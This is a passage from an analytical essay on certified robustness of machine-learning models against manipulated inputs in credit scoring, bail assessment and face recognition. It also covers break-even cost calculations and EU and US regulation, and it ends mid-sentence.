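Whether a radius of 1.16 is large depends on what the attacker can do. In 2019, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested smoothing against adversarial eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the picture. Suppose that the picture is 112 × 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the frames change each value they cover by 0.4. The ℓ2 length of the change is:

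0.4 × √(0.065 × 112 × 112 × 3) ≈ 19.8

The frames change the image by 17 times the certified radius. Within the radius, an attacker could change only eight color values by 0.4 each, which is fewer than three pixels. To certify a decision against the frames with p = 0.99, the system would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 8.5, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, and that would make any face unrecognizable.

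Wu and colleagues' experiment agrees with the arithmetic. They trained a model to recognise 10 people and smoothed it at three noise levels. Its accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak versions of the attack, and often to nearly zero under strong ones. These accuracies were measured in an old test on a small model, with the frames added digitally. The result is consistent with the mathematics, because the certificate doesn't cover changes that large. Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, also got past certificates by exceeding the certified radius, in their case by changing hair colour, make-up or glasses.

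Patch certificates suit such attacks better because they assume a limit on the area the attacker can change, rather than on how much he can change it. They rely on a fact that Wang and colleagues point out: someone in front of a camera can't alter the background around his face.

One way to obtain a patch certificate is to cut the picture into strips, have a model classify each strip separately, and choose the class with the most votes. If a 112-pixel-wide picture has 28 vertical strips, each 4 pixels wide, a sticker 10 pixels wide can touch at most four of them, so it can move at most four votes from the winner to the runner-up. A result of 19 to 9 would still be 15 to 13 in the worst case, so the decision is safe whatever the attacker prints on the sticker. The same sticker could turn 17 to 11 into 13 to 15, so that result gets no certificate.

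Glasses are much harder to defend against, because they cross nearly every vertical strip. Horizontal strips would help, since frames 30 pixels high could touch nine of 28 strips, and the winner would need at least 24 votes. But each vote would be based on a strip only 4 pixels high, and that much chin or forehead probably isn't enough to recognise someone. Larger pieces would be easier to recognise, but glasses would touch a larger share of them. Face paint could reach almost every piece, and a deepfake would replace all of them.

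### Certificates for face templates

The proofs so far concern models that choose from a list of answers. For a face recognition model, the proof has to establish a limit on how much the template can change.

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, use noisy copies of an image to limit how far a change to the image can move the system's output. The system computes a template for each copy, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the templates, and returns its centre. If a ball of radius R around this centre would still hold more than half of the templates after any permitted change to the image, then the smallest ball for the changed image has a radius of at most R. That ball also holds at least half of the templates, so the two balls share at least one. Each centre is at most R from the shared template, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

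Because finding the smallest ball can take too long, Kumar and Goldstein choose the computed template with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the limit to 3R. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence.

To certify a match, the system has to compare this limit with the threshold. A threshold cosine similarity of 0.35 corresponds to a straight-line distance of 1.14 between two templates of length 1. If a genuine user has a similarity of 0.8 to his stored photograph, the distance is 0.63, which is 0.51 below the threshold distance. His match is safe if 3R is less than 0.51, so R must be below 0.17. If an impostor starts with a similarity of 0.1, his distance is 1.34, and the system can rule out a match only if R is below about 0.07. In this example, certifying protection against impersonation requires much steadier templates than certifying it against dodging.

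Center smoothing still limits the change to the image by its ℓ2 length. For a change of 1.0 with σ = 0.5, the ball of radius R must contain almost 98% of the templates from the noisy copies. For a change of 19.8, the size of the eyeglass-frame change, it would have to contain nearly all of them, including those from copies where noise ruined the face.

A simpler method directly smooths the decision between "match" and "no match". *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for perceptual hashes, which are short codes for recognising slightly altered copies of known images. The attacker can change only the new image, not the stored reference, and the radius is again σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The method also alters the reference slightly before publication to widen the margin.

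The same assumptions would fit a phone that stores its owner's template. They don't fit a bank that opens accounts online, because a proof that treats the document photograph as fixed would not cover blended pictures like those in the ABN AMRO case.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues recently built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They also claim the best results to date on three collections of smaller pictures. Their certificates hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing, which hold only with high confidence.

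Lin and colleagues replaced much of the repeated sampling in smoothing with a direct calculation. They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with nearly a tenth of the computation. On two small computers the method was up to 494 times faster, which could matter for a door camera or a phone.

The 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues are out of date, but they show what such percentages mean on ImageNet:

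| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy without an attack, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a change few people would notice. Accuracy without an attack also fell as the noise increased, because the noise hid details the model needed to recognise images.

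The 2026 results don't come from face recognition or credit data, so a bank or police force can't use them to work out what share of its own decisions it could certify. ImageNet models choose among 1,000 kinds of object, whereas a face system compares two people who may not have been in its training data. A lender with a monotonic credit model could calculate certified accuracy itself by deciding how far each entry in a file could change, then running the model on the most favourable version of each file.

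*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes some newer methods that save computation by replacing the proof for each input with a weaker, statistical guarantee about inputs in general. For example, a system might guarantee that 99% of its confident decisions have a radius of at least 0.5. That could be useful against random errors such as camera noise, but an impostor who can choose among thousands of stolen identities would look for one in the remaining 1%.

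## Do high stakes call for proof?

Certificates cost almost nothing for a small credit model, but for face recognition they cover much smaller changes than real attackers make. One argument for requiring them anyway starts from the consequences of a mistake:

1. Wrong decisions about loans, bail and identity do serious harm, partly to people who did nothing to cause them.
2. Attackers look for the inputs on which a model does worst, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform against them.
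3. Defences that researchers judged only by experiment have repeatedly failed against stronger attacks.
4. Institutions that make such decisions therefore need mathematical guarantees.

### The case for guarantees

People harmed by a manipulated decision often can't correct it. A tenant whose passport copy ends up in a fraudster's bank application may not find out for months. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, say that American courts are poorly equipped to address racial bias in tools such as COMPAS, because challenges are costly, public defenders are overburdened and trade secrecy often blocks scrutiny. A defendant who suspected a false entry would face the same obstacles.

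Kireev and colleagues show that average accuracy can be far from performance under attack. On a dataset of about 600,000 card payments, their undefended fraud detectors had an average accuracy of 75.5%. They let an attacker change only the card type, the email domain and the type of device. The attacker could turn nearly every test payment into a successful attack against one of the detectors, a neural network, at an average profit of $125.

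The most distinctive part of the argument is the history of defences being broken. *Position* describes a cycle in which adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, and others proposed a defence called distillation, which attackers also defeated. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke many existing methods for detecting adversarial examples, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

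A defence can pass a test by making attacks harder to find without preventing them. Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard rounds income down to the nearest 0.5 before calculating the score. The refused applicant's income of 0.1 becomes 0, and her score is −0.32. A tiny rise in income doesn't affect the score, so the gradient for income is zero and a gradient attack does not change it. But if she overstates her income by 0.4, the rounded figure becomes 0.5, her score rises to 0.28, and the lender approves the loan. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found flaws of this kind in several published defences.

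Later reviews suggest the pattern continued. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) conclude that later tests found flaws in most defences that had seemed effective, and that these defences contributed little measurable progress. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, also describe progress as slow, even on what they call the "toy" problem of small changes to inputs, and partly blame careless testing.

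These failures of careless testing are also a reason to test better, so they don't by themselves establish a need for proof. Gilmer and colleagues point out that much depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on one method, the defender can collect examples and train a model to recognise them, but those examples soon go out of date if attackers can study the finished model and adapt. In either case, a certificate holds for every input in its set, which no experiment can guarantee.

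### Attackers who leave the certified set

A guarantee is worth little if real attackers submit inputs that it doesn't cover. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study games unrelated to any specific security concern, and they classify attacks by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could detect | A photograph with slightly altered pixels |
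| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A face in a convincing mask |
| Anything that contains a required element | A loan application that pays into the fraudster's account |
| Anything at all | Any picture held up to a stolen phone |

In their boxing example, people who watch the illegal stream want to see the fight and don't care if the picture is obviously cropped, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. In their mask example, the size of the change has no clear meaning, because the camera never saw the face underneath. Most image certificates cover only part of the first row.

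Certificates may not cover even that row if the attacker spreads the change differently. *Position* gives a formula for converting a certificate from one measure of distance to another. An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 on a 112 × 112 colour picture guarantees safety when every value changes at once only if each changes by at most 0.006, or about 1.5 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Kakizaki and Yoshida's digital changes to faces went far beyond such limits, and fooled small face recognition models about 90% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the models.

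Evidence about criminals also suggests that they use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

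*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade network intrusion detection. Computed attacks also tend to work less well outside the laboratory. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks on commercial cloud services were less effective than research papers had suggested.

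This evidence is weaker than it looks. The phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any computed attack that made the detector confidently wrong. An incident database can't list attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

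A defender of proof can also reply that certificates can cover more than tiny changes. A lender with a monotonic model can check the most favourable file an applicant could submit, however different it is from the original. But the realistic set of files may be too large for a model certified against all of them to remain useful. If applicants can claim any income, a refusal is safe only when no income would reverse it, and a model whose refusals all met that standard could hardly use income at all. The proof would correctly show that unchecked income is unsafe to use, but it would not remove the danger.

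### Stable decisions that are wrong

A certificate shows that small changes to the input won't change a decision, but the decision can still be wrong. *Position* adds that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too.

On the scorecard, a bigger lie even produces a stronger certificate. The honest applicant is refused with a score of −0.20, and changes of up to 0.067 in every feature cannot reverse that decision. If she overstates her income by one standard deviation, her score rises to 1.00, and the false approval withstands changes of up to 0.33, five times as large. An employee who took a large radius as a sign of an honest file would therefore trust the wrong applicants.

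Robustness can also keep a wrong refusal in place after the error behind it is corrected. Suppose the applicant's bank had failed to report her credit limit, so her credit use was recorded as 0.4 instead of 0.1. The correct figure gives her a score of 0.04, which would qualify at the original cut-off of 0. But if the lender had raised its cut-off to 0.30 to withstand changes of 0.1 in each feature, it would still refuse her.

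That damage depends partly on how carefully the lender defines the feasible set. A margin of 0.30 guards against false figures for credit use and late payments, which the applicant can't easily fake. If she could falsify only her income, by up to 0.1, the cut-off would only need to rise to 0.12. Her corrected file would still fall short, but by much less.

Certified accuracy doesn't count wrong decisions, but a lender can calculate it only for people whose repayment it has observed, which excludes most of those it refused. *Position* responds to the objection that any added protection is an improvement by arguing that the word "guarantee" may lead institutions to neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

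### The cost to honest people

A model often becomes less accurate when its makers stop it from using features that attackers can change. On the card payments, removing the three changeable features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training against attackers with a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was the better choice. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can require 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, although the total would still be small for a lender whose network has two neurons.

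Results for monotonic credit models and for Kireev and colleagues' profit-based training suggest that the loss isn't inevitable, so an institution has to measure it on its own data.

An average can also hide a large loss for a small group. If making a model robust causes errors for an extra 1.5% of honest applicants, those errors could affect 1% of a majority and 4% of a minority that makes up a sixth of the total. This gap could arise even if the model doesn't use group membership. For example, if a larger share of one group's creditworthy members score just above the old cut-off, a higher cut-off will exclude a larger share of them.

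Dooley's 2022 thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, finds that attackers may be able to change decisions about some groups, such as Black people, more easily across many models. He estimated these differences with both attacks and randomised smoothing. In a separate test of commercial programs that find faces in pictures, image noise and similar damage caused more errors for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. That test involved no attackers, and finding a face is easier than recognising whose it is.

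These results complicate the objection. If decisions about one group are easier to change, an undefended model already exposes that group to more impersonation or more false alarms, and a good defence might narrow the gap. But a defence that applies the same noise level or margin to everyone might give that group fewer certificates. Dooley's results show that robustness can differ between groups, but not which of these effects certified training would have.

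### Checking the input instead

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can manage the risk more cheaply without a robust model. They suggest making it harder to obtain a decision, such as by requiring a credit card to register, and adding human-written rules. Retraining a model every few months can spoil an attack designed for the old version. They also recommend checking a random sample of decisions against carefully verified answers, which would show how common attacks are.

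One of their case studies is the hat sticker, which they note an operator could crop out of the picture. Another is a face recognition company that left its code and training data open to anyone on the internet. This ordinary security failure made white-box attacks possible, and preventing it would have been easier than defending against the attacks with a robust model.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can take home and study, where they consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. For example, researchers worked out how to get malicious files past Cylance, an anti-virus program, by adding text from the product's own list of trusted files.

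Checking the input also has limits. A self-employed applicant may have no payslip, so a strict income check can exclude honest people, much as a robust model does. Reviewing a booking charge can take days, but a bail recommendation may be due within 24 hours. Face recognition systems usually check for masks and deepfakes with another neural network, which an attacker can also try to fool.

### A break-even sum for loans

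These costs are directly comparable when they are all in dollars. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that all errors cost the same. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is how much accuracy the robust model gives up, the robust model is the better choice when the share of cases that are attacks exceeds z / A. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

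The paper advises most companies against robust models, partly on the view that these models help most when the ordinary model is inaccurate. Its formula implies the opposite, since a more accurate ordinary model (a higher A) lowers the share of attacks needed to justify a robust one. The advice instead depends on attacks being rare and not too costly. As the paper acknowledges, a fraudster who moves a loan abroad can cost the lender far more than an honest borrower who defaults.

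An invented lender shows the effect of unequal costs. Manipulation succeeds 60% of the time and costs $8,000 per success. A certified model stops all of it but misjudges an extra 1.5% of honest applicants, at $2,000 each. If p is the share of applicants who manipulate, the two models cost the same when:

p × 0.6 × $8,000 = (1 − p) × 0.015 × $2,000

This gives p = 30 / 4,830, or about 0.6%. Among 10,000 applicants, 62 would try to cheat and about 37 would succeed, costing roughly $298,000. The certified model would prevent that loss but misjudge 149 honest people, which would also cost about $298,000.

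Now suppose the lender could instead check incomes for $5 per application and stop 90% of the manipulation:

| Share who manipulate | No defence, cost per applicant | Certified model | Income check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.80 | $29.97 | $5.48 |
| 0.6% | $28.80 | $29.82 | $7.88 |
| 1% | $48.00 | $29.70 | $9.80 |
| 5% | $240.00 | $28.50 | $29.00 |

The certified model is better than having no defence once more than 0.6% of applicants cheat, but it is better than the income check only when nearly 5% do. A lender that already checks incomes would gain from adding the certified model only if about 6% of applicants cheated, because the check alone prevents most of the losses.

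The 0.6% threshold depends on how much of the manipulation the certificate covers and how much of the harm to honest applicants the lender counts. If the certificate covered only half of the manipulation, the threshold would double to 1.2%. If the lender counted only $200 of lost profit for each honest applicant it wrongly refused, it would adopt the certified model at a manipulation rate of 0.06%, and those applicants would bear the other $1,800 of harm each.

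Even the share of manipulators is hard to measure precisely. If an audit of 2,000 random files found 12 manipulations, the estimate would be 0.6%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3% to 1%. The income check would look worthwhile anywhere in that range, but the lender still wouldn't know whether the certified model was worth its cost.

### Why the sum cannot settle a bail case

Suppose a court replaced its bail formula with one that unproven charges can't influence. Fewer people would be held because of inflated charges, but the new formula would also miss some dangerous defendants whose charges were accurate. To find the break-even point, someone has to decide how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

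If the percentages are the same as in the loan example, the answer depends on a single ratio:

| Harm of missing one dangerous defendant, relative to one wrongful detention | New formula pays once this share of charges is inflated |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 0.6% |
| Equally bad | 2.4% |
| 10 times as bad | 20% |
| 100 times as bad | 71% |

A defence lawyer and a victim's family could accept every measured fact and still choose different rows. Putting a monetary value on the harms wouldn't settle the disagreement. A court could estimate the wages a defendant lost during three days in jail, but there is no agreed price for the time away from his children, the pressure to plead guilty, or an assault by someone the court released.

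The two harms also fall on different people. A lender can cover its losses on one loan with the profits from another, but releasing one defendant doesn't compensate another who stayed in jail on a charge that failed. Many people would say the jailed defendant was wronged even if the formula produced the lowest total harm. Judging the formula only by total harm means rejecting that view.

The facts needed for the calculation are also missing, because the San Francisco records don't show how many charges officers deliberately inflated or how many judges followed the result.

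### How far the argument holds

For loans, high stakes justify proof when it takes almost no extra work, as with monotonic models. If a lender can confirm a salary for a few dollars, high stakes don't justify an expensive proof that the model resists false salaries. The case for proof is stronger when the lender relies on features it can't check and finds through audits that manipulation is common.

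The stakes are highest in bail cases, but a guarantee about the model would help least there. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a short public formula, so anyone can already prove how a charge will affect its result. The danger is that the formula will correctly process a charge that shouldn't be there. A proof can still identify defendants whose result would change if one unreviewed charge were removed, so that a lawyer or judge knows to look at that charge first.

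The claims about determined attackers and failed defences are most convincing for face recognition, but requiring proof that a system withstands small pixel changes would still leave a bank open to the frauds that prosecutors have described. The bank has better reason to spend the money on checking the source of the picture and the document, even though neither check offers proof.

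## What the law and the stakes require of deployment

Checking where an input came from often protects a lender or a bank better than an expensive proof about the model. No EU or US regulator has made either a general requirement for loans, bail and face recognition. The EU has a law on resilience to manipulated inputs, but its main duties don't apply yet. US rules deal much more with explaining decisions than with protecting them from manipulation.

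### The European duty of resilience

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes most of its duties on uses it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It names adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate", but it sets no error rate, perturbation budget or test.

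The wording covers attacks on software more clearly than false entries on a form. Paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That description clearly fits an impostor who injects a video into a face check. It fits less well when a loan applicant overstates her salary or a police officer enters an inflated charge, because both are allowed to enter that kind of information. Paragraph 4 calls for resilience to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from a system's interaction with people, so it may cover a careless mistake in a police booking. A court could read either paragraph more broadly.

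*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) interprets "robustness" and "cybersecurity" in Article 15 as both requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and finds shortcomings in the provisions. In Clark and Hadfield's terms, Article 15 is performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets the company choose the method. The result is still vague, because "appropriate" will mean little until technical standards and benchmarks define it.

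Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that matter here:

| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit category |
| Assessing the risk of reoffending for police or prison authorities | High-risk, and banned if it relies only on profiling or personality traits |
| Helping a judge to interpret facts and apply the law | High-risk |
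| Identifying people remotely by searching a database of faces | High-risk, with a ban on most live police use in public places |
| Verifying that a person is who he claims to be | Exempt from the biometric category |

The last exemption covers the systems that criminals are known to have attacked. The fraudster at ABN AMRO and the man accused in Murcia both faced checks that compared one person with one document. Money-laundering law still requires banks to identify their customers, but Article 15 would not normally apply to the face comparison.

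The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep an old credit model exempt for years, though it would need to know whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even for systems already in use. That deadline probably covers RisCanvi, the Catalan prison instrument.

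The same regulation restates that a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer of face recognition software would need to read that declaration closely, because good password and update practices don't stop someone from fooling the software with a patterned sticker.

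### Rules in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

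The guidance recommends testing a model before use, assessing the quality of its inputs and having independent experts challenge it. It doesn't discuss applicants who alter those inputs on purpose. One recommended check compares predictions with what later happened. This would reveal unexpected defaults only after the bank had lost the money, and it wouldn't show whether lying or a recession had caused them. The guidance also excludes simple rules from its definition of a model, so it probably doesn't cover a bank's rule for when to ask for a payslip, even though that rule may do more to prevent false income claims than anything in the model.

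The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to learn the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary lets the lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a right to learn the key factors behind a credit score.

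State rules on pretrial tools focus on access. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, surveyed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. They report that Idaho guarantees access to a pretrial tool's model and training data, and California to the model or its formula. This access helps a lawyer find a wrong entry, but neither rule requires anyone to verify the booking charge before a judge sees the score.

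States that regulate police face searches mostly limit what officers may do with a match. A 2024 Maryland law prevents a match from being the only basis for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. Virginia's 2022 law sets a numerical standard for the software, which must have achieved at least 98% true positives in a relevant NIST evaluation. That evaluation measures accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a model could pass and still fail against face paint.

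NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides a shared vocabulary, but nobody is required to use it. Its digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, address the frauds in the police cases more directly. They direct services that verify people remotely for federal agencies to guard against both presentation attacks and injected media. Adoption is voluntary for private banks.

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof of robustness. Article 15 would allow a company to offer one as evidence, and a future standard could require one, but its drafters would first have to define the set of inputs that the proof must cover. For a monotonic credit model, they could list the unverified entries and their plausible ranges, but nobody has an equally natural way to define the set for a face in front of a camera.

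### Reasons that double as instructions

The EU Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) makes it harder to avoid the conflict between explaining automated decisions and preventing people from gaming them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check found the customer's credit too weak. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

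The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, because it would not be intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

That is very close to recourse. The refused applicant from the invented scorecard might be told that an extra $5,000 of income would have got her approved. She could use this to decide whether to wait for a pay rise, or she could enter a false, higher salary on her next application. A Regulation B notice that named only "income" would give her less to exploit, but also much less to plan with. In Nairobi, participants who lacked the formula often changed the wrong behaviour, so vague reasons also lead honest applicants to waste effort.

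Companies can't avoid the duty simply by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. A lender might similarly argue that disclosure would help applicants game the system, but the ruling concerned trade secrets. The lender would also have to explain why it accepts an entry that it expects people to fake.

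Verifying the decisive inputs removes most of the conflict. If an applicant's employer confirms her salary, the lender can tell her exactly how much more she needs to earn without making a false claim any easier. Verification doesn't fully solve the problem for inputs such as phone use, where the record is accurate but people can still change their behaviour just for the score. For those inputs, the lender has to accept some gaming, give the feature less weight or stop using it.

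### Safeguards around the model

Checking facts at their source is the best-supported defense for loans, because it works against lies of any size and, in the invented break-even calculation, cost less than a certified model unless cheating was common. Baviskar assumes that an attacker can't change audited fields, which is reasonable for a balance that a credit bureau reports directly but not for a payslip that the applicant uploads. When someone opens a bank account, the signed photograph from a passport chip is better than a picture of the printed page. For bail, the equivalent is having a prosecutor review the charge before anyone calculates the score.

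Dropping features that nobody can verify is simpler, but in Kireev and colleagues' tests the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to severe, so a lender should measure the loss on its own data. As a compromise, a lender can give such features smaller weights, as the robust rule in Nairobi did.

A bank can also limit what a customer can do after a single automated approval. Suppose a false identity costs $150 to prepare and one attempt in ten succeeds, so a fraudster spends an average of $1,500 for each account opened. If a new account can move only $1,000 until the customer passes a second check, the fraudster loses money on average. The cap has to apply across linked accounts and devices, and it would inconvenience an honest customer who needs to pay a deposit on a flat. A bank would need its own fraud records to set the cap.

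### Which cases to send to a person

A lender that sends only borderline scores to an employee will miss large lies, which can put a score well clear of the cut-off. A better rule asks whether the decision depends on something unverified. The lender can recalculate each approved score with the unverified entry set to a cautious value, as here on the invented scorecard:

| Applicant | Stated income | Credit use | Late payments | Score as stated | Score with average income |
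|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates her income | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Has a strong bureau record | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Only the first approval depends on the stated income, so only that one needs a payslip. The second applicant could be lying too, but the lie would not have changed the decision.

A court could do the same by recalculating a bail recommendation without each charge that a prosecutor has not yet reviewed. This would add considerable work. In San Francisco, more than a quarter of recommendations depended on charges that later failed. The court would have to refer more cases than that, because nobody knows in advance which charges will fail.

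The person who receives the file also needs time, evidence and authority. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Two officers comparing the same two similar faces may make the same mistake, so a useful review would include other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in the city that day.

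### Logs, audits and appeals

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight, according to recital 66, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Users of these systems must generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Many loans default later than that, so a lender that deleted the original entries after six months would have no record to investigate.

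The log should show who supplied each entry, who changed it and whether anyone verified it. Auditors can then look for a broker whose customers all report similar salaries, or an officer whose violent charges rarely survive. Simple monitoring of averages is likely to miss this. One common measure, which Baviskar includes in a set of tests for lenders, is the population stability index:

index = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

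Here pₖ is the earlier share of applicants in income band k, and qₖ is the current share. If the share in a band just above a cut-off rises from 10% to 14%, and all other applicants are grouped into a second band, the index is about 0.015. Analysts commonly ignore values below 0.1. But among 10,000 applicants, the same rise puts 400 extra people in one narrow band, far more than chance would explain. An auditor who suspects gaming should directly examine the bands near known cut-offs.

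Baviskar also reports that the share of a model's scores attributed to each feature often shifted before the model's accuracy fell. That shift could be a useful early warning, though it would be much fainter if only a few applicants cheated.

Appeals can catch wrongful loan refusals and detentions, but they miss fraudulent approvals because nobody contests them. People also need to be able to challenge the disputed entry, which can require access to the formula as well as the file, as Glenn Rodríguez's parole case showed. A bail appeal that takes a week may come too late to save the defendant's job.

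### The case for not automating

Some decisions may be unsuitable for automation even with all these safeguards. A face search can turn a passer-by into a suspect without their knowledge, and a successful attack can easily be repeated wherever the same software is used. In 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. A ban prevents false matches from the software, but it also prevents agencies from using it to find missing people. The argument for restricting automated bail decisions is that good average performance doesn't help a defendant who is held because of an inflated charge.

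Human decisions are open to manipulation too. Teachers in New York raised exam marks above the pass mark, and the fraudsters who used the false ABN AMRO accounts persuaded bank customers by telephone to move their own money. Abolishing a bail formula would leave the inflated charge on the charge sheet, where the judge would still read it. It would also make the effect of inflated charges harder to measure, because Lum and colleagues could rerun San Francisco's written rules with different charges, which is not possible with a judge's decisions.

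A court can keep a bail formula but restrict how its scores are used. A low score could speed up release, while a high score could lead only to a hearing, with a lawyer present and no detention recommendation on the form. An officer who inflated a charge could then delay release but could not produce a recommendation to detain. This seems a better use of a bail instrument than New Jersey's charge rules. The delay would still harm the defendant, so the hearing would have to take place within hours.

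Automated loan decisions need less restraint because a lender can usually verify the facts and reverse a mistake. Face checks are reasonable for opening accounts remotely, as long as they are not the only check.

### When the owner chooses the model

All of these safeguards assume that the threat comes from the inputs. Chou and colleagues examined a different problem, in which the file stays the same and the model's owner looks for a model that gives a chosen person the desired answer. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. The researchers count a model as near-equal if:

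L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L*

L(f) is the model's error on data it was not trained on, L* is the error of an honestly chosen reference model, and ε is the tolerance, usually 1% in the tests. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

In what they call hard manipulation, the owner edits a finished model. A credit model built from decision trees adds up one number from each tree, taken from the "leaf" where the applicant lands. Suppose the owner of a two-tree model adds 0.5 to leaves A and C and subtracts 0.5 from leaves B and D:

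| Applicant | Leaf in first tree | Leaf in second tree | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A | C | +1 |
| Second applicant | A | D | 0 |
| Third applicant | B | C | 0 |

Only the target's score changes. A fourth applicant who landed in B and D would lose a point, which might reveal the edit, but a larger model has enough leaves to cancel the changes for everyone except the target. Chou and colleagues prove that this works for any target if the scored people's patterns of leaves are linearly independent, meaning no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Their model of home-equity credit had 12,748 leaves for 7,545 distinct patterns.

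The edit barely affects measured accuracy. If the target's predicted probability of default goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and the target repays, the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36. Averaged over 2,000 people, that adds 0.0001 to the Brier score. Across four public datasets, an owner could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one while staying within the 1% tolerance.

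Soft manipulation leaves no edited numbers behind. The owner trains many plausible models, varying ordinary choices such as how to treat missing values, and keeps one that gives the desired result. Chou and colleagues trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models for each dataset and counted the people whose decision at least one near-equal model reversed:

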